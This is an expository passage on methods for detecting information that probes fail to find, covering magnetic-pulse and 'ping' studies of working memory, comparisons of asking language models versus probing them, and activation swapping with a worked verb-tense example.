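Neuroscientists have also tried to make uncued items readable again without a cue. One method is transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held against the head sends a brief magnetic pulse that activates the neurons beneath it. *Cognitive Control, Not Time, Determines the Status of Items in Working Memory* (Fulvio and Postle, 2020) describes an experiment by Rose and colleagues in which a single pulse made the uncued item decodable again. This happened after the first cue, when the item might still be needed, but not after the second, when it was no longer needed. That pattern suggests that the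 brain keeps items it may still need in a hidden form and drops the rest. But the item had also been in memory longer after the second cue, which might explain the difference.

Fulvio and Postle (2026) separated these explanations by adding a task with only one cue, after which people could immediately forget the other item. They recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 12 people and could not decode the uncued item in either task without a pulse. The table shows when that item became decodable after a pulse.

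| When the pulse came | Might the uncued item still be needed? | When it became decodable |
|---|---|---|
| Two-cue task, after the first cue | Yes | At the pulse |
| Two-cue task, after the second cue | No | About 1 second later |
| One-cue task, after the cue | No | About 1 second later |

The pulse brought back even items that people no longer needed, so an item's return does not show that the brain was keeping it for later use. The timing difference is also less precise than it looks, because each time point combined 1.5 seconds of recording and the result "at the pulse" therefore includes activity from after the pulse.

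A bigger problem is that, before the pulse, the classifier could not reliably decode even the cued item, which people were actively remembering and later recognised almost 90% of the time. Because this positive control failed, the classifier's failure on the uncued item is no evidence that the brain stored that item in an unusual way. Lewis-Peacock and colleagues have the stronger result, because their classifier stopped detecting the uncued item while still detecting the cued one.

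Other researchers have found that a "ping", a strong visual stimulus shown during the delay, makes remembered items easier to decode. *Pinging the brain with visual impulses reveals electrically active* reanalysed their data and found that ongoing brain activity already carried these items before the ping, though the signal was weaker for unattended items than for attended ones. The ping may have made the items easier to decode by reducing random variation between trials, or by briefly strengthening the activity.

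A small change of this kind can turn a failure into a success. Suppose the average activity for two categories differs by a quarter of a standard deviation. The best possible AUC is then about 0.57, which is hard to distinguish from 0.5 with 100 test trials. If a ping halves the standard deviation, the AUC rises to 0.64, which is usually detectable, and the ping would seem to have revealed hidden information even though the activity already contained it.

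Storing items in the connections between neurons could produce the same result. *Neural mechanisms of attending to items in working memory* simulates a network in which a decoder can read only the attended item from the neurons' activity. An indiscriminate pulse of activation makes the other items decodable, because strengthened connections have preserved them. The reanalysis of pings does not rule out this explanation for magnetic pulses, which, unlike pings, affect people's memory performance.

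The two accounts differ on how the brain stored the item, but under both, the item was stored when the classifier failed to detect it. So a researcher who only wants to know whether a failed probe missed something does not have to choose between them.

### Asking the model

If a model can follow instructions, researchers can ask it for the feature. *Behavior and Representation in Open-Weight Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (Da Ros, Di Gaspero and Roitero, 2025) compares asking with probing on descriptions of four kinds of optimisation problem, such as colouring a graph so that connected points have different colours. It tests five language models with 3 to 120 billion parameters.

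Some features were stated in the text. For example, a graph's description might give its number of points as 100 and its number of connections as 1,902. Others had to be calculated, such as the average number of connections per point, which for this graph is 2 × 1,902 / 100, or 38.04. Da Ros and colleagues counted an answer as accurate if it was within 1% of the correct value. The models were reliable on features stated in the text and much worse on those that required calculation. Probing was generally more accurate than asking the models about the harder features, but sometimes the models answered accurately when the probes did not.

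A correct answer in such a case shows that the model can obtain the feature, but not that the probe missed something in the vector it read. A model asked for the number of connections can copy "1,902" from the description. The probes read a single vector, which combined the last-layer vectors for all the tokens after the model had processed the description without a question. They also had only a few hundred examples of each problem from which to learn how to predict an exact number. However, probes can exploit correlations between features, so a good score does not show that the model has done the calculation.

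Wrong answers are harder to interpret. Da Ros and colleagues found that the Llama models usually failed by giving a wrong number, while the gpt-oss models often declined to answer when a feature required a lot of calculation. When asked to explain its steps, the smallest Llama model often reached its output limit before giving an answer. The researchers recorded both these unfinished responses and refusals to answer as missing values.

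Asking the 70-billion-parameter model for the steps improved its answers on every group of features. But a correct answer obtained this way doesn't show that any of the model's vectors contained the feature when it finished reading the description, because the model could have worked the feature out afterward by writing down intermediate results.

*Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) reports a clear case in which probing did better than asking the model. The feature was how strongly a speaker emphasises each word when reading a sentence aloud, on a three-level scale. The labels came from an existing dataset, whose creators had calculated them from audiobook recordings. The model, Qwen3.8 27B, saw only the text.

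| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Each word's most common label | 62.0 |
| Linear probe, word vectors without context | 62.9 |
| Linear probe, best layer | 66.7 |
| Asking the model, no examples | 58.6 |
| Asking the model, 500 examples | 62.0 |

If the researchers had only asked the model about emphasis, they might have concluded that it has no information beyond how each word is usually emphasized. But the probe did better with the model's later representations than with context-free word vectors, which shows that those representations contain more than each word's usual emphasis.

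Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested whether the model ranked words correctly by emphasis but put the boundaries between levels in the wrong places. Adjusting its answers with labelled examples raised accuracy only to 62.3%. Asking which words a reader would say longest and loudest did not help either. But the answers did contain some information about context. For words that speakers sometimes emphasise and sometimes do not, the model's adjusted answers distinguished the two cases with an AUC of 0.63, compared with 0.69 for the probe and 0.52 for a probe on the context-free word vectors.

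The question and the labels may have been about slightly different features. The labels describe how one person read the sentence, and two people reading the same text agreed on only 63.8% of the labels. The model may have given a sensible reading based on the sentence's meaning, which Talman and Chatzikyriakidis think is the most likely explanation. A probe learns whatever the labels measure, but a model has to infer this from the question and any examples.

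Qwen2-Audio, which receives sound as well as text, did even worse when asked. A linear probe on its language part scored 74.4%. The version trained to follow instructions scored 39.2% when given the recording and the question, below the 48.0% it would have scored by always giving the most common label. When allowed to answer freely on 20 sentences, it mostly repeated the words without labelling them. Because it had not followed the instructions, its answers could not show what information it had picked up from the recordings.

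### Swapping activations

Asking a network a question changes its input, and many networks cannot answer questions. Researchers can avoid both problems by copying activations from one ordinary run to another, as Huang and Chang did with images of shapes. This method requires pairs of inputs that differ in the feature and lead to different outputs.

Take a language model and the beginnings of two sentences, "Yesterday they put the cups away and" and "Every day they put the cups away and". The model should prefer "washed" as the next word in the first sentence and "wash" in the second. The word "put" looks the same in both tenses, so its vector can differ between the sentences only because of the words before it. The researcher proceeds as follows:

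1. Run the model on both sentences and save the vector at "put" from one layer.
2. Run the "yesterday" sentence again, but replace that vector with the one from the "every day" sentence.
3. Measure how far the model's preference moves towards "wash".

If *p* is the probability of "wash", given that the next word is either "wash" or "washed", the size of the effect is

(*p* after the swap − *p* for "yesterday") / (*p* for "every day" − *p* for "yesterday").

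Suppose *p* is 0.1 for "yesterday", 0.9 for "every day" and 0.5 after the swap. The effect is 0.4/0.8, or 50%, so replacing this one vector moves *p* halfway from 0.1 to 0.9. As a control, the researcher copies the vector from another past-tense sentence, such as "Last week they put the cups away and". If that moves *p* just as much, the swap has probably only disrupted the model. The researcher should also repeat the test with many sentences and other verbs that do not change form, such as "cut" and "shut", because "every day" differs from "yesterday" in more than tense (for example, it also suggests a habit).

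We can use the method without knowing how the model stores tense. Suppose the model uses the earlier code, which stores tense in whether two coordinates have the same sign. Logistic regression can extract no information from this code, and LEACE would change nothing, but copying both coordinates still transfers the tense completely.

If the researcher replaces every vector in a layer, the later layers receive exactly what they would have received from the other sentence, so the output always changes completely and the test is meaningless. Copying too little can hide a feature that the model uses, because other positions may also hold the tense and "yesterday" is still in the input. When a swap has no effect, the copied part may lack the feature, or the model may have got it from elsewhere. A partial effect may mean that the copied part carries only some of the feature, like the rough signal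 for more objects that Huang and Chang found.

Swapping activations between inputs cannot detect a feature that has no effect on the output. If a network recognises handwritten digits regardless of ink colour, it gives the same answer for a red 7 and a blue 7, so copying activations between them does not change the answer, whether or not the network encodes colour. To test for colour, researchers would have to fine-tune the network to name the ink colour and see how quickly it learns.
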